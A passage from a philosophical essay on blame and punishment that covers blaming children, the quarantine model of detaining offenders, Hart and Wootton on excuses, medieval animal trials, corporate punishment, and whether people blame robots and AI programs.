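The right comparison also depends on the view. On Smart's view, researchers would only need to see whether reproached pupils hand in more homework than pupils whose teachers encourage them. On Jefferson's, they would need to know whether a child treats others better when no adult is watching, and whether the child can say why it matters. A reproach could easily get more homework handed in without having these other effects.

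Suppose good studies found that blaming children did them no good, and that encouragement worked better. The consequences would differ from view to view.

| View | What would follow |
|---|---|
| Smart | Teachers should stop blaming pupils. Those whom only praise can influence would be responsible in a reduced sense at most. |
| Vargas | The practice of blaming children would lose its justification, but a child with the right capacities could still be responsible. |
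| McGeer | Expecting things of children might still build their abilities, but resentment and indignation would seem less necessary for it. |
| Jefferson | Adults should give up blaming children where they can. Children would stay partly responsible if gentler ways of holding them responsible worked. |
| Fricker | Adults should use whatever brings children to understand what they did. |
| Queloz | Blaming a child could still be justified by what the child did, but there would be less reason to be confident in the practice. |

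Jefferson's view is the most vulnerable, because she makes both the justification of blame and the definition of a responsible agent depend on blame's effects. She can protect the definition by counting explanation and encouragement as ways of holding someone responsible. But if every successful way of teaching a child counts, the claim that holding children responsible improves them could hardly turn out to be false.

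Brink and Nelkin use the same possibility to argue that blame can't be defined by its function. If parents learned that blame had never produced remorse or better behaviour, they would conclude that blaming their children had been a mistake, not that they had never done it.

This is a good argument against defining blame by its effects, but it leaves open whether those effects explain why people blame. Blame might have lasted because it worked on adults in small groups, and parents might then have used it on children with less success. To test that explanation, researchers would need to study adults as well.

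The studies would also give Smart's master no reason to change his mind about who was at fault. He could stop reproaching his pupils, praise them when they worked and set them a good example, and still think that the lazy boy was at fault and that Tommy was not.

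## Detaining dangerous people without blaming them

A society that stops blaming murderers still has to decide what to do with them. The philosophers Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso, who both deny that anyone deserves to suffer for what they have done, propose treating dangerous offenders much like people who carry a dangerous disease. They would let the state confine offenders to protect others, but not make them suffer more than that protection requires.

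### The comparison with quarantine

Caruso, in *The Public Health-Quarantine Model*, gives the argument in four steps:

1. Nobody deserves punishment just because they have knowingly done wrong.
2. Many people who carry dangerous diseases are not responsible for having caught them.
3. The state may still quarantine some of these people, because everyone has a right to protect themselves and others.
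4. For the same reason, the state may detain a dangerous criminal even if he doesn't deserve it.

The right to self-defence also limits what the state may do. Pereboom (2021), in *Crime, Protection, and Compassion*, imagines an intruder who comes to kill you. You may knock him out if you have to. But if he trips and you tie him up, you may no longer hit him, even if you had threatened to. An offender in custody is like the tied-up intruder. Pereboom concludes that the state may keep a violent offender away from people he might hurt, but may not inflict further suffering on him.

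Caruso's principle of least infringement requires the state to use the least restrictive measure that protects the public. For some minor crimes, that might only be monitoring. People in detention should lose their liberty but keep their other rights, such as voting, health care and phone calls to their families. A state that detains offenders should also try to rehabilitate them, just as a state that quarantines sick people should try to cure them. Pereboom suggests that the duty to rehabilitate may be stronger because offenders don't deserve to be detained.

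Caruso also points out that a health system needs quarantine only when prevention has failed. He wants the state to concentrate on causes of crime such as poverty, homelessness, abuse and mental illness. People who believe criminals deserve punishment can agree with this part, since they also want less crime.

One weakness of the comparison is that a cholera patient can't decide not to be infectious, while most offenders can decide not to offend. The legal scholar Michael Corrado objects that we don't quarantine people with HIV, because they can avoid infecting others and the threat of punishment gives them a reason to. Caruso replies that quarantine would be wrong here because less restrictive measures work, and that the ability to respond to reasons matters when the state judges how dangerous someone is. This is a good reply, but it brings back much of the ordinary distinction between people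 who can control themselves and people who can't, though Caruso still denies that such control makes anyone deserve to suffer.

### A murderer who is no longer dangerous

Suppose a man kills his wife, and there is good reason to think he will never hurt anyone else. If danger is the only reason to detain people, the state should let him go. The philosopher Saul Smilansky objects that the quarantine model would therefore deter too few people, and gives the example of greedy relatives who murder someone for an inheritance.

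Pereboom thinks that killers who pose no further threat may be extremely rare. He also allows some punishment to deter others. If the state can justify a penalty to stop an offender from repeating the offence, it may make the penalty somewhat harsher when this would deter other people much better or more cheaply. The offender must still be able to live a reasonably good life. This permits fines, so the greedy relatives could lose their money. It also permits prison terms of perhaps several months, but not life imprisonment.

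Detaining offenders to frighten others seems to use them as a mere means. Pereboom answers with an example that draws on the philosopher Victor Tadros. Alice and Bob tear down part of Zoë's fence and trample her plants. It seems fair to make Alice and Bob repair the damage, rather than two innocent people who are also available, even if nobody deserves the work. Offenders as a group make an expensive system of police and courts necessary, so they may owe society some compensation too.

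This defence may not work if the husband endangers nobody. Pereboom's rule allows the state to increase a penalty that it can already justify as protection against the offender, and in this case there may be no such penalty. The duty to compensate might justify one on its own, but time in prison does not make up for harm the way repairing a fence makes up for damaging it.

Even if Pereboom can close the gap, a man who murdered his wife might spend only a few months in prison. Most people would probably find this outrageous. Pereboom can reply that their outrage comes from the belief in desert that he rejects, but he still needs to show that such short sentences would deter enough people.

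### Whether harsh penalties deter

Suppose a thief stands to gain 100 and cares only about money. A 5% chance of a 2,200 fine costs him 110 on average, and so does a 50% chance of a 220 fine. If only the average cost matters, the two threats deter equally well. Pereboom cites the criminologist Mark Kleiman, who argues that short prison sentences are often especially effective, particularly when people expect to be caught. If Kleiman is right, the state can deter crime while doing much less harm to each offender.

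The quarantine model depends on this being true because it limits how severe a penalty can be. If the largest fine it permits for this theft is 500, the thief will stay honest only when his chance of being caught is above 20%. A state that gives up harsh penalties therefore has to be good at catching people.

Some other evidence supports the same conclusion. In Alam and Rai's money game, doubling the penalty that a punisher could impose made no clear difference to how often people shared. But we can learn little about prison from small losses in an online game. Pereboom also points out that Norway and several nearby countries have much less crime and reoffending than the United States, although Norwegian prisons are famously comfortable. He acknowledges that the reasons are complicated, and the comparison can't show that comfortable prisons reduce crime, since these countries differ in many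 other ways. But it does count against Smilansky's claim that prisons must be harsh to deter enough crime.

Farina, Lavazza and Levin, in *Pushing the boundaries of the quarantine model*, treat Pereboom's and Caruso's views as largely the same, but Pereboom and Caruso disagree about deterrence. Openly detaining dangerous people will discourage others from committing crimes, even though that isn't why the state detains them. According to Pereboom, Caruso thinks this side effect would be enough even for crimes such as large-scale embezzlement. Pereboom doubts it, because American penalties for such crimes are already harsher than this kind of detention and the crimes are still fairly common. But that may instead be because penalties do little when offenders expect to escape them.

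*Deterrence and Self-Defence* raises a further doubt about punishing some people to deter others. We may have few ways to protect ourselves from someone who is already dangerous, but we have many fairly harmless ways to keep people from turning to crime. Punishing people to deter others is therefore unlikely to be our only option. This supports Caruso's emphasis on prevention, though a state that has neglected its schools for decades can't improve them soon enough to prevent next year's burglaries.

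### People who have done nothing yet

Health officials quarantine disease carriers before they infect anyone. Critics including Corrado, Smilansky and John Lemos worry that the state could likewise detain people who seem dangerous but have committed no crime.

In *Retributivism, free will skepticism and the public health-quarantine model*, Caruso opposes preventive detention in practically all real cases because liberty matters, governments would probably misuse the power, and tests for violent tendencies are unreliable and could be invasive. Caruso therefore adopts Jean Floud and Warren Young's "presumption of harmlessness", which protects people from preventive detention as the presumption of innocence protects them from punishment.

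Caruso allows rare exceptions. In one example, someone has secretly given a man a drug that makes him virtually certain to murder at least one person in the next week. There is no antidote, and the man is too strong for monitoring to work. Caruso says that even the believers in retribution he has asked would lock the man up until the drug wore off.

Real predictions are far less certain. Suppose 200 people in a population of 10,000 will commit serious violence, and a test correctly identifies 80% of them and clears 80% of everyone else.

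| Illustration | Will be violent | Will not be violent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the test | 160 | 1,960 | 2,120 |
| Cleared by the test | 40 | 7,840 | 7,880 |
| Everyone | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

For each violent person the test flags, it also flags about 12 harmless people, because harmless people are so much more common that even a small share of them outnumbers the violent ones. If the state detained each flagged person for ten years, harmless people would spend a total of 19,600 years in detention, or more than 120 years for each violent person detained.

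Better tests would help, but they would have to be very accurate. A test that was right 95% of the time for both violent and harmless people would still flag 490 harmless people and 190 violent ones. It would have to be right 98% of the time before half of the people it flagged were violent.

Pereboom describes a study in which Avshalom Caspi and colleagues (2002) followed 442 men in New Zealand and looked at a gene variant that earlier research had linked to aggression. Of the men who had this variant and had suffered severe abuse as children, 85% developed some form of antisocial behaviour. These risk factors may predict violence less accurately than that figure suggests, because only 33 men in the study had been severely abused, with or without the variant, and antisocial behaviour need not be violent.

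Men who had the variant and had suffered any maltreatment made up 12% of the group but accounted for 44% of its violent convictions. Suppose the state used this combination to flag people in the illustration, and the 200 violent people were distributed as the convictions were. The state would flag 1,200 people, of whom 88 would be violent and 1,112 would not. It would again wrongly flag more than 12 people for each one it flagged correctly, and it would miss over half of the violent people. Caspi and colleagues were studying causes of violence, not designing a test, so a tool built for prediction might do better. Still, a factor can be strongly linked to violence and be a poor reason to lock someone up.

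The right to self-defence doesn't seem to justify detention on this evidence. In the first illustration, about one in thirteen of the people flagged is dangerous. If one in thirteen strangers who came to your door meant to kill you, you would be entitled to keep the door locked, but not to knock them all unconscious.

Prediction is much easier once someone has committed a crime. Kris Henning and Christopher Frueh (1996) studied a group programme in Vermont prisons. Of 96 men who had not taken part, 68 faced a new charge after their release. A test that was right 80% of the time would have correctly flagged about 54 of those 68 and wrongly flagged about 6 of the other 28. A past offence does more than a test score to separate people who are likely to offend from those who aren't. The new charges could be for any crime, though, so this doesn't mean that serious violence is equally easy to predict.

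Threats can also be good evidence. In California, Prosenjit Poddar told his therapist that he wanted to kill Tanya Tarasoff. The therapist thought Poddar should be detained, but a supervisor overruled him, and Poddar killed Tarasoff. The state's Supreme Court later held the therapist and his employer liable because they had not warned her. Pereboom thinks the state should have detained Poddar instead of leaving Tarasoff to protect herself. He would let the state detain dangerous people who are mentally competent, but only if they have shown that they intend to cause harm, a condition Corrado suggested. Caruso adds that many signs of this intention, such as a video announcing a school shooting, may already be crimes.

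### Letting people predict themselves

One objection to detaining people in advance is that tests of who is dangerous are unreliable, but good enough tests would answer it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a reason to wait for a voluntary act that would apply even if the tests were reliable. His 1958 paper *Legal Responsibility and Excuses* examines why criminal law excuses people who act by accident, by mistake, under threats or because of some mental illnesses.

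The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that punishing people whom no threat could have stopped is a waste of suffering. Hart points out that this doesn't follow, because punishing someone who was insane might still deter others who hope to get away with a crime by pretending to be insane. A system without excuses might even prevent more crime, but Hart thinks we should want excuses anyway.

He compares them with the rules for wills, contracts and marriages. The law generally doesn't enforce a will that someone made by mistake or under threat, because it doesn't carry out what that person really chose. Excuses likewise give people's choices more influence over what happens to them. Hart asks us to imagine criminal law without them, and describes three things we would lose:

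1. We could no longer predict nearly as well whether we would be punished. Someone may be fairly sure they won't hit anyone on purpose this year, but they can't be nearly as sure that they won't knock someone over.
2. Our choices would have less influence on whether we were punished.
3. We could suffer a penalty without having got any satisfaction from breaking the law.

Hart calls criminal law that recognizes excuses a "choosing system", in which people can find out the penalties for breaking the law and decide for themselves whether to obey it.

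The third point is the weakest. Hart says that even under a brutal government, we might be thankful that bad laws punish only those who got some satisfaction from knowingly breaking them. Matravers and Cocoru find this odd in *Revisiting the Hart/Wootton debate on responsibility*. If Nazi law punished Jews for failing to register, it is hard to be thankful that it punished only those who knowingly refused and spared those who forgot.

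The first two points apply to preventive detention. In the illustration, 1,960 harmless people would lose their freedom, and they might be unable to prevent it, because nobody can choose a different gene or a less violent father. If the state waits until someone commits a voluntary crime, these people can keep their freedom by not attacking anyone. The state also doesn't have to predict what each of them will do, because it can announce a penalty and leave them to predict and control their own behaviour.

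So holding one another responsible also allows people to live alongside others whose behaviour they can't predict, without first finding out who is dangerous. The drawback is that some violent people remain free until they hurt someone. In the illustration, the test would have identified 160 of them. Hart knew that protecting individuals in this way could make the law less effective at preventing crime, but he thought the protection was worth it.

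Someone who denies that people deserve blame or punishment can accept most of this argument. Hart says it doesn't matter whether our choices have causes, since they still affect what happens to us and we still value having that influence. Caruso comes close to this position when he says competent people should usually have the liberty to commit a crime before the state restrains them.

But Hart's argument explains whom the state should leave alone better than it explains why the state may punish anyone. He admits he doesn't know what to say to a critic who asks whether we are justified in punishing even a deliberate criminal. Hart thinks the aim of criminal law is to reduce crime, so he also needs evidence that punishment does this.

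### Guilt first and the state of mind later

Barbara Wootton, a British social scientist and magistrate, disagreed with Hart about excuses. She thought a court should first find out only whether the accused did what the law forbids, and consider their state of mind afterwards, when deciding how to stop them from doing it again.

One of Wootton's reasons was that courts can't reliably tell people who couldn't control themselves from people who simply didn't. Matravers and Cocoru describe her use of the case of Byrne, who killed a young woman in a hostel and mutilated her body. He successfully argued that his responsibility was diminished, partly on the grounds that what he had done was so horrible. Wootton thought it was circular to use a crime as evidence of a disorder and then use the disorder to excuse the crime.

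Hart replied that courts also look at an offender's history and mental state, and that the law can't ignore intention entirely. Often the only difference between an attempted crime and an innocent act is what the person meant to do. But he distrusted courtroom arguments about whether a disordered person could have controlled himself. He suggested that courts consider mental abnormality only after conviction, which Matravers and Cocoru call a striking concession.

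Wootton's reasons for waiting until someone commits a crime were mainly practical. Assessing everybody would be too much work, and a crime is the best evidence that someone needs to be stopped. An easy and accurate test would remove both reasons. Hart would still have a reason to wait, because detaining people before they commit a crime takes away their chance to choose differently, even if the test is right about them.

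### How long to hold someone, and in what conditions

Under the quarantine model, those deciding whether to release someone have to predict his behaviour again. Corrado objects that a person who remained dangerous could be detained for ever, whereas a deserved punishment ends.

Caruso accepts that this could happen in a few cases, but he wants strong safeguards. Courts could not impose a sentence longer than about 20 years. After that, the state could extend detention only for short periods, and would have to prove each time that the person was still a serious threat, for example because he had been violent in prison. Norway has a similar system. It sentenced Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in 2011, to 21 years, which it can extend by five years at a time.

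Caruso also argues that belief in desert hasn't protected prisoners from endless detention. In the United States, one prisoner in seven is serving a life sentence or one so long that it amounts to the same thing. Many of them would probably go free under his proposal, because people are much less likely to reoffend as they get older. Shaw, in *Justice without Moral Responsibility*, acknowledges that the present system does poorly at rehabilitation but says it also has vital protections for offenders' rights. Caruso's 20-year limit would keep one such protection. But the limit doesn't follow from the comparison with quarantine, since nobody would release an infectious patient because 20 years had passed. That may be why he allows extensions.

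Humane detention could also be expensive. Smilansky argues that if offenders don't deserve to lose their freedom, the state has to compensate them by making detention as pleasant as possible. He calls this "funishment" and once compared it to a five-star hotel. Pereboom replies that decent accommodation and help with returning to society would be enough. This seems right if we take the comparison with quarantine seriously, because people in quarantine are entitled to good care but not to luxury.

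The state could also save money by detaining fewer people. Caruso cites a report by the Brennan Center for Justice, which found that 39% of American prisoners, about 576,000 people, were in prison with little benefit to public safety. If the United States released them and kept the same prison budget, it could spend about 64% more on each remaining prisoner. Some of that money would have to go to treatment and supervision for the people released, but decent conditions need not cost more than the present system.

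### Whitman before and after the shootings

These views would give different advice about a person whose behaviour is hard to predict.

| View | Before any harm | After harm |
|---|---|---|
| Desert | There is nothing to punish yet, so detention needs some other reason. | Punish the offender as much as he deserves, even if he is no longer dangerous. |
| Hart | Announce the penalties and let people choose. | Punish people who could have obeyed the law, and excuse those who couldn't. |
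| Wootton | Wait until someone does what the law forbids. | Convict him whatever his state of mind, then do what is most likely to prevent a repetition. |
| Caruso | Deal with the causes of crime. Detain people only in extreme cases, including some serious mental illness. | Use the least restrictive measure that protects others, and offer rehabilitation. |
| Pereboom | As Caruso, but also detain people who have shown an intention to cause harm. | As Caruso, but allow fines and short sentences to deter others. |

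Four months before the shootings in Austin, Charles Whitman told a psychiatrist that he had thought about going up the tower and shooting people. Few of these views would clearly have allowed the state to detain him for that, because he had not said he intended to do it, although Pereboom might have wanted to know more about his plans. Many people have violent thoughts and never act on them, so a rule strict enough to stop Whitman would probably have locked up many harmless people.

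The views disagree much more about what to do once someone is no longer dangerous. Suppose the police had captured Whitman alive, and surgeons had removed the tumour and established that he would never be violent again. Caruso would have little reason to keep him in detention, and Pereboom could justify only a short sentence. Hart would ask whether Whitman had been able to obey the law that day. Someone who believes in desert would ask much the same question and, if Whitman had been able to obey, would want him to suffer for the killings even if punishing him protected nobody.

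## Blaming animals, companies and machines

Charles Whitman understood what it was to be blamed, whatever his tumour did to him. People also blame pigs, companies and robots. Blaming an ordinary adult can correct the wrongdoer, warn others, get compensation for the victims and express the broken norm, all at once. Blaming other targets may serve only some of these purposes. If people blame by quick rules that developed for dealing with other people, we would expect them to sometimes blame things when doing so achieves nothing.

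### A sow and six piglets

Shortly before Christmas 1456, at Savigny in Burgundy, people caught a sow and her six piglets with the body of a five-year-old boy, Jehan Martin. *Casting Justice Before Swine* (Gins, 2023) reconstructs the case from the court's record, now known only from a transcript published in 1829. The pigs were jailed, but the defendant was their owner, Jehan Bailly, whose negligence the court blamed for the death. The judge asked Bailly three times whether he had anything to say against punishing the sow, and he said no. After taking advice on Burgundian custom, the judge convicted the sow of murder and homicide. An executioner came from about 60 kilometres away and hanged her by the hind feet from a tree.

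The piglets had blood on them, but nobody could prove that they had eaten any of the boy. The judge offered to return them to Bailly if he promised to hand them over should proof turn up. Bailly did not want them back, so the court declared them ownerless and gave them to the lady of Savigny.

Later writers embellished the story. The Library of Congress' *Animals on Trial* (2016) quotes a version by Chambers in which the court acquitted the piglets partly because of their youth and their mother's bad example. In Gins's account of the record, the court acquitted them only for lack of proof. Gins also found no sign that the sow was tortured, though the historian Michel Pastoureau says she confessed under torture.

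Legend has changed another case even more. A sow at Falaise, in Normandy, was supposedly hanged in human clothes, with wounds that matched her victim's, and a painting in a local church supposedly showed the scene. Dubois (2017), in *L'exécution de la truie de Falaise en 1387*, traces the clothes and the painting to Langevin, a priest writing in 1826. Langevin said the painting had been whitewashed over in about 1820, but his 1814 book on the town does not mention it, even though he served at that church and the painting would still have been visible.

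The surviving record is the hangman's receipt. He was paid ten sous for dragging and hanging a sow that had eaten a baby's face, and ten deniers for new gloves. Dubois points out that the receipt doesn't even prove there was a trial.

The legend matters because matching wounds would be a clear sign of retribution. *Judging the Goring Ox* (Goodwin and Benforado, 2015) calls the case a "particularly compelling example" of retribution, but the experiments it reports are much better evidence.

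### Anger at animals

Goodwin and Benforado think that studies of human offenders can't easily separate retribution from deterrence. They asked 121 Americans how much various facts should matter for each aim. The harm done scored 4.43 out of five for retribution and 4.46 for deterrence, and the offender's motive scored 3.81 and 3.67. Sentences that depend on harm and motive could therefore serve either aim, which weakens Carlsmith and colleagues' conclusion that their students based their sentences on what offenders deserved.

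The two aims are easier to separate when people punish animals, because hardly anyone expects animals to learn from one another's punishment. When 204 people rated the idea that killing one shark would deter other sharks, their average rating was 1.46 on a scale from one to nine.

In one experiment, people judged cases in which an animal destroyed property or killed a dog, a homeless man of 53 or a girl of ten. The greater the loss seemed to them, the more they thought the animal deserved to die. In another, people thought the guilty animal deserved to die more than an almost identical innocent one. The same two patterns appeared when people judged whether it was acceptable to make the animal suffer as it died. Killing a dangerous animal protects people, which might explain some of the judgments about killing, but making it suffer protects nobody.

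People can want to punish a target that will never understand the punishment. We would expect this if the urge to punish depends on a few cues, such as a harm and something that seems to have acted.

Anger explains less about why courts punished animals. By Burgundian custom, if an ox or a horse killed someone, the local lord was to confiscate and sell it, while other animals were to hang by their hind feet. An ox that kills is no less guilty than a pig, so the custom probably treated them differently because an ox was worth more. Practice could differ, as when Dijon executed a horse in 1389. The custom prescribed the same upside-down hanging for Jews. Gins argues that this form of hanging marked both pigs and Jews as less than human, so a court that hanged a pig did not necessarily think of it as a person.

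### What the trials did for people

Gins thinks the Savigny trial helped restore order after a horrifying death, warned people to watch their pigs and children, and let the local authorities show that they pursued justice.

Profit is a less likely purpose, although the jurist Philippe de Beaumanoir suspected it in 1283. The lady of Savigny gained six piglets from one case, but trials were expensive. *Criminalising Animals in Medieval France* (MacGregor, 2019) reports that in 1349 a Norman prison held one pig for 146 days and charged the same daily rate as for a human.

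Money may explain the trials of insects and rodents better. *Vermin Trials* (Leeson, 2013) describes how church courts in France, Italy and Switzerland appointed lawyers for these pests and threatened them with excommunication. In a case that began in 1587, villagers offered some weevils their own piece of land. The weevils' lawyer replied that it had too little food for them, and the court sent experts to inspect it. The outcome is unknown because the last page of the record was destroyed.

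Leeson explains the trials by the Church's dependence on tithes, usually about a tenth of the harvest, which farmers could easily evade by hiding part of their crops. The Church threatened tithe evaders with the same curses it used on pests, so farmers had more reason to fear a curse if the beetles left after a trial. A long trial gave the beetles time to leave for other reasons, but if it went on too long, their departure would not convince farmers that the curse worked.

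Suppose a farmer thinks there is a 10% chance that the curse works, and will pay his full tithe only if he thinks the chance is at least 20%. The court can set the length of the trial so that the beetles would leave on their own four times in nine.

| Out of 100 trials | Beetles leave | Beetles stay |
|---|---|---|
| The curse works (10) | 10 | 0 |
| The curse does nothing (90) | 40 | 50 |

If the beetles leave, the farmer should now put the chance at 10 in 50, or 20%, and he pays. The court therefore persuades him half the time, even if he knows it chose the trial's length for its own benefit.

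Some courts told the villagers to pay their tithes, as one at Troyes did in 1516 when it cursed some insects. Leeson also mapped 46 trials between 1450 and 1700 and found them concentrated in areas with many witch trials or many Waldensians, heretics who denied that the Church's curses could hurt anyone. Leeson admits that these data are crude. Areas with busy courts might have held more trials of every kind, regardless of concerns about tithes. Gins objects that theologians and jurists often opposed the trials, and that popular pressure kept the trials going. Both explanations could be true, since farmers may have demanded trials that also benefited the clergy.

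Leeson leaves pigs out of his theory, and the two kinds of trial probably need different explanations. The farmers mainly wanted the weevils to go away. A pig that had killed a child was no longer a danger once it was in prison, so anger is a more plausible motive for hanging it, even if the hanging also served the authorities.

### Who pays when a company is guilty

A company has no feelings to hurt, but its managers can understand a complaint and respond by changing its rules or replacing staff. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that people can fittingly hold a group responsible if it meets three conditions:

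1. It faces a choice between options that differ morally.
2. It can understand those options and get the evidence it needs to judge them.
3. It has enough control to choose between them.

A group can meet these conditions even when each member deserves little blame. Suppose three directors agree to sell a drug only if it is both safe and effective, and vote on each question separately. Anna thinks it is safe but ineffective, Ben thinks it is effective but unsafe, and Clara thinks it is both safe and effective. Each question passes by two votes to one, so the company sells the drug even though two of the three directors think it should not. If the drug harms someone, the main fault may be in how the company makes decisions, which the company can change.

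When a company is punished, people bear the penalty. In 2002 an American jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff shredded documents about its client Enron. The fine was $500,000, or less than $18 for each of its roughly 28,000 American employees. The firm's collapse was a far greater penalty than the fine. Clients had begun to leave before the verdict, and the firm then gave up auditing public companies. Thousands of people who had never worked on Enron had to find other jobs.

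In 2005 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction, partly because the jury instructions allowed a conviction even if the firm sincerely believed it was acting lawfully. So intention mattered even for a company. By then the firm had almost ceased to exist, so little of it remained to benefit from the ruling or learn from the original punishment.

### Robots and a bail program

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two surveys, each of 200 people, about bail decisions based on real cases from Florida. In the cases described in one survey, either a human or a computer program gave advice. In the other, the human or the program made the decision. People blamed the program about as much as the human, and were about as willing to say that it should compensate anyone harmed. But they were less inclined to say that the program had the duty or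 the authority to protect people.

The answers about compensation are odd, because a program has no money. Some people may have been thinking of the company behind it. They may have been blaming the company too, so the survey doesn't establish that people were angry at the program itself.

One cue may be how independent a machine seems, but the evidence is mixed. In an experiment by Furlough and colleagues, described in Stedtler and Leventi's *Who is responsible?* (2025), people blamed a non-autonomous robot in a story about as much as the surroundings, and an autonomous one almost as much as a human. But Stedtler and Leventi also cite an experiment in which people held partners more responsible when those partners seemed less able to act and reason for themselves. They call for more research on how people blame robots.

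Blaming machines may also affect how people treat one another. In one experiment, men preferred female voices for apologetic voice assistants and interrupted the assistants more often than women did. If such habits carry over to how men treat women, blaming a machine could harm women even if the machine feels nothing.

### Wanting someone to punish

Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that robots will leave people wanting to punish someone when nobody deserves it. The argument is roughly this:

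1. When an agent causes harm, people look for someone who deserves to be punished for it.
2. Robots will cause more and more harm.
3. So people will want to punish the robots, or those who made them.
4. Robots lack the moral capacities that would make them deserve punishment, and their makers often won't deserve it either, since they can't foresee everything that a learning machine will do.
5. So people will often want to punish someone when there is no fit target.

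Danaher thinks compensation is an easier problem. The law could make someone pay whether or not they were at fault, or an insurance fund could pay the victims.

The experiments with animals support the first premise better than Carlsmith's research does, on which Danaher partly relies. But the wish to punish may not always be strong, since most victims in Heffner and FeldmanHall's money game chose equal compensation instead of punishment.

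The fourth premise depends on the case. Danaher accepts that people deserve punishment if they are reckless or grossly negligent. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road, later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and Uber faced no criminal charge. The driver may well have deserved blame, but the case also shows how easily punishment can fall on whoever was closest to the machine. Under List and Pettit's conditions, the company may also be at fault for poor testing or supervision, even if no single engineer could have foreseen the crash. Some people have targeted the machines themselves, throwing rocks at self-driving vans near Phoenix and slashing their tyres.

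Machines may also become more capable. A system that can discuss moral reasons and revise its plans comes closer than a self-driving car to meeting List and Pettit's second condition for responsibility. Meeting that condition would not settle whether the system could deserve to suffer.

### Other ways to do what blame does

People can often achieve the four purposes of blame without blaming the animal or the machine.

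| Purpose | Animal | Company | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the wrongdoer | Train it or confine it | Penalise it, so that it changes its rules or staff | Have its developers repair or retrain it |
| Warn others | Penalise careless owners | Publicise the penalty to other companies | Penalise careless makers and operators |
| Compensate victims | Make the owner pay | Make the company pay | Make the owner or maker pay, or use an insurance fund |
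| Express the norm | Condemn the owner's carelessness, if there was any | Convict the company or demand an apology | Hold a public inquiry |

Punishing a company can serve all four purposes, provided that the penalty doesn't destroy the company. When an animal or machine causes harm, those purposes mostly have to be pursued through the people responsible for it. Expressing the norm is hardest when none of those people did anything wrong, because there is nobody to condemn.

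In 1317 a horse killed a man at Bondy, near Paris, and its owner hid it from the judges. MacGregor reports that the owner had to pay a fine and the value of the horse, but this did not satisfy the judges, who had a figure of the horse dragged and hanged. The hanging showed everyone who saw it that the court condemned the killing, even though the figure couldn't learn anything or compensate anyone.

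An inquiry into a robot accident could express the same condemnation in words. The victim's family might still want someone to suffer, as Heffner and FeldmanHall's participants did when they imagined being victims of serious crimes.
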